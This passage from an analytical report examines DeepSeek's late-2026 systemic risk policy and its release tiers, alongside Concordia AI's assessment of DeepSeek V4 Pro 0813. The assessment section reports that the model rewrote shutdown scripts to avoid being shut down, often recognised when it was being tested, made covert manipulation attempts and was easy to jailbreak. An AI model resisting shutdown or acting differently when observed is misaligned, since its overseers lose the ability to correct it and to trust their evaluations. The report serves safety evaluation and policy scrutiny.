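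Defenders of the grades can reply that outsiders cannot credit safety work they cannot see, such as the frontier-risk tests DeepSeek reportedly ran in 2025. Chinese regulators may know more, and an F from a foreign panel may mean little to them. People elsewhere who download DeepSeek's weights have only the public record, and they cannot learn from it whether DeepSeek found a model safe, found it dangerous or never checked.

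## The outside assessment and the risk policy of November and December 2026

Outsiders got much more evidence about DeepSeek's approach to severe risks in late 2026. On 26 November, Concordia AI published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. On 3 December, DeepSeek published its first safety framework, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The policy covers much of what the Seoul signatories promised, but it doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing the most important evidence behind its decisions. The document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Guancha.

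### Concordia AI's assessment of V4

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the evaluators designed, ran and interpreted the tests themselves. DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. These terms rule out the most obvious ways a client could shape a report, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has some reason to be lenient.

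The evaluators compared the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They tested five areas.

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit security holes, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may lower the knowledge needed for some laboratory work |
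| Chemistry | Knows a lot of chemistry, but does not match the strongest models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than its predecessor's; avoids harmful persuasion more than before, but clearly less than other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models and the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own services. It was also substantially safer than its predecessor.

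The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. The real rates could be higher or lower, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised that it was in a test, including on a benchmark for resistance to shutdown. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the situation as a game and behave worse.

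The model also remained easy to jailbreak. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attacks that adapted to its defences. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the biggest gain in biology. DeepSeek's own researchers had found a similar gap in R1 a year earlier.

The evaluators could only query the model through an interface and read its answers; they had no access to its inner workings. Such tests cannot show how easily someone with the weights could train away the model's safety behaviour. The assessment may also have come late. The numbers in the model's name appear to be a date, and if so, the results were published more than three months after that version.

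### How the policy works

DeepSeek's twelve-page policy sets out how the company decides whether and how to release a model. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to the *Beijing News* article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes deception, power-seeking and self-replication. DeepSeek's earlier general account of its models left out most of these risks.

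The company assesses risk during training, at deployment and at major updates. Before a release, its evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safety measures reduce the risk enough. The question about tendencies matters because, as Liu reports, DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to.

DeepSeek then decides separately whether to offer the model online and whether to release its weights. Before releasing any weights, the company tests the model in all four areas without guardrails, a sensible response to the weakness that both R1 and V4 showed. Press accounts of the policy do not mention a harder test, in which evaluators retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour, as a determined attacker might.

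The conditions for releasing weights depend on a model's tier. DeepSeek compares each model with the best open-weight model and the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company does this separately for each risk area and does not use overall benchmark rankings.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
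|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safety measures, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a phased release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a safety margin, an internal record of that margin and approval by the ethics committee |

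DeepSeek uses a red-line analysis to judge how close the residual risk comes to an intolerable level. The analysis draws on five red lines in version 2.0 of a risk management framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that these red lines depend on where people use the model, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

DeepSeek also estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and how uncertain those estimates are. The technology site Zhidx reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) that DeepSeek records the model's "marginal contribution", or how much risk it adds to what already exists, as well as its cumulative contribution. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with that release. Phoenix Tech reported in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) that DeepSeek can pause, use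 another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

An AI science and technology ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is useful, but the committee makes the final decision, and it includes people from the teams that build and sell the models.

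An invented example shows how the tiers work. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 out of 100 on cyberattack skill and the best closed model scores 80. In biology, the figures are 70 and 85. DeepSeek builds a model that scores 82 on cyberattacks and 50 in biology. (DeepSeek has announced no such scale, and the numbers only stand in for its experts' judgement.)

The model would be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. Its average of 66 is only one point above the best open-weight model's, so an overall ranking could have hidden the danger. Because of the cyberattack result, the policy would allow DeepSeek to release the weights only after documenting a safety margin in that area. DeepSeek might still offer the model online with guardrails, or it could try to remove some of the model's hacking ability and test it again.

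### How it compares with the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments do not bind DeepSeek, but they are a useful standard for judging its policy because they describe what other developers agreed a framework should contain.

| Seoul commitment | DeepSeek's policy | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk that someone can check | Red lines taken from a published framework, with no fixed numerical limits | Partial |
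| Set out measures to keep risk below the thresholds | Safety training, guardrails, data filtering and protection against theft of weights | Mostly |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk cannot be kept below the thresholds | Do not release a model whose residual risk is unacceptable | Deployment only |
| Consider outside evaluations where appropriate and explain how outsiders are involved | Summaries of outside evaluations in model cards, and outside experts on the committee when needed | Partial |
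| Report publicly on how the company carries out its commitments | A statement with each model about the risks assessed and the reasons for release | Partial |

The biggest gap is that DeepSeek's reported promise covers only releases, not development. When safety results during training are worse than expected, the company looks for the cause and adjusts its data, training or detection methods. A dangerous model could therefore stay in use inside DeepSeek, where someone might steal it or it might act against its developers' wishes. The policy includes security measures against theft, but they don't deal with a model that is dangerous to its own developers.

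DeepSeek's mitigations are closer to the Seoul commitments. For L2 models, the company prioritises measures that still work after people download the weights, which is the right priority for an open-weight developer. Its licences and terms of use offer less protection. Zhidx says they will cover the harms in the policy, but ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows use for almost any purpose. Criminals would also be unlikely to obey a stricter licence.

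DeepSeek has recently accepted more outside scrutiny than it is reported to have promised. It paid Concordia AI for an assessment and gave up any veto over the results, but accounts of the policy do not mention a requirement to have every model assessed this way or to wait for the results before release. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek takes its red lines. That makes it well qualified to test DeepSeek's models, but less suited to judging whether the red lines are strict enough.

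The policy would give the public more information about each model than DeepSeek used to. Every model card will list the risk areas the company assessed, summarise the results, including any from outsiders, and explain why the company released the model. The institute's panel had given DeepSeek an F in July 2026, partly because it could find so little of this information for V4.

The policy's availability is less certain. Guancha published screenshots of DeepSeek's transparency page from 3 and 4 December, and only the earlier one lists the document. Guancha relied on copies that social media users had saved, and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text, fixing a fault on the page or reconsidering the policy. A company that withdraws its framework after a day does not meet the Seoul standard of publication, even if copies still circulate. Nothing public suggests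 that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy.

### Missing numbers and unpublished analyses

ChinaTechNews criticises the policy for relying on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and for not committing DeepSeek to publish its full analyses of safety margins for top-tier models.

The lack of numerical thresholds is the smaller problem, because the Seoul commitments did not require them. A company could define a clear threshold in words, such as a model's ability to complete a certain kind of attack without expert help. A precise figure can also give false confidence when nobody knows how well a test predicts real harm.

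The bigger problem is that outsiders would struggle to check whether an L3 model had crossed a red line. They could read the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines and the reasons in the model card, but not necessarily the analysis of the safety margin, meaning how far the model was from the line. DeepSeek requires an internal record of this margin, but no account of the policy gives a minimum size for it. Two experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the margin was enough.

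DeepSeek has a fair reason to withhold some details, because a full account of a model's hacking capabilities could help attackers, and the Seoul commitments allow for that. But the company could publish a shortened analysis, or let an independent evaluator read the full version and report whether it supports the decision. Without either, organisations that download the weights for high-risk uses may have to run their own tests. ChinaTechNews expects some of those covered by the European Union's AI Act to do so anyway.

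Enforcement also depends on DeepSeek. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep their own promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet faced that test in public, because it has not announced that it is withholding a model under the policy.

### Tiers that depend on rivals

A more basic weakness is that the tiers measure a model against its competitors. In the invented example, DeepSeek's model scores 82 on cyberattacks and is L3. If a rival releases the weights of a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. DeepSeek then no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to release it, even though the model is as capable as before. If several companies used the same rule, each release could make the next one easier.

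DeepSeek's best reply is that its release would add little risk in that situation. Anyone who wanted a powerful hacking tool could already download the rival's, so holding back a weaker model would deprive researchers and defenders of its benefits without stopping many attackers. DeepSeek builds this argument into its assessments by recording each model's marginal contribution to risk. The policy is slightly stricter than the argument requires, since a model that only equals the best open-weight one is L2 and still needs extra checks.

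The reply works well when two models are alike, but models can differ in more than capability. A weaker model may be cheaper to run, easier to jailbreak or more likely to resist its users. Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. DeepSeek also records cumulative risk, but that record does not appear to affect a model's tier.

V4 Pro 0813, for example, would probably count as L1 in every area, because Concordia AI found its dangerous capabilities to be below those of the best open-weight models in each one. Its tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts and its weakness against jailbreaks would not move it to a higher tier. DeepSeek could still act on those findings in its standard assessment, which covers tendencies as well as capabilities, but the policy would not require the committee to approve the release.

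The reply is weaker still when closed models advance. If a closed model reaches 90, DeepSeek's model, at 82, falls from L3 to L2 even if nobody has released a stronger open-weight model. Releasing DeepSeek's weights would give attackers something new, because they cannot download the closed model and its developer can monitor them or cut off their access. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval, but it would no longer have to document a safety margin. It could reduce this problem by requiring a red-line analysis of any model above a fixed capability level, whatever its rivals had done.

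### What may have prompted the policy

In the passages that *National Business Daily*'s *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reproduced, DeepSeek justifies the policy by saying that models have become much more capable and that a growing body of research suggests the most advanced ones could cause systemic harm. This explains why a developer would want a framework, but not why DeepSeek published one in December 2026, long after other developers did, so explanations of the timing are inferences.

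One possible reason for DeepSeek's policy is pressure from other companies. Guancha reported that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced steps to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing weights. DeepSeek would have stood out more if it had then stayed silent. American developers were also becoming more cautious in public. OpenAI said in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Liu describes these events alongside DeepSeek's policy but does not claim that they caused it.

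The work with Concordia AI probably played a larger part. DeepSeek must have commissioned the assessment some time before it was published, so it was already preparing to say more about severe risks before the late November announcements. The assessment and the policy cover the same risks, both deal with testing without guardrails, and the policy uses red lines that Concordia AI helped write. DeepSeek may have planned the two together, although it has not said so.

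Investors may also have been a reason for the policy, since experts had partly blamed Chinese developers' earlier silence on the lack of a fundraising motive. By 19 November 2026, Yicai had reported on 31 investors in a DeepSeek funding round. New shareholders might want to see how the company manages its risks, but there is no public evidence that any asked for a policy.

DeepSeek also gave up little by adopting the policy at this point. If V4 is L1 in every area, the stricter rules would not have held it back. DeepSeek will have more to give up when it builds a model that matches the best closed ones in a dangerous area and has to decide whether to withhold the weights.
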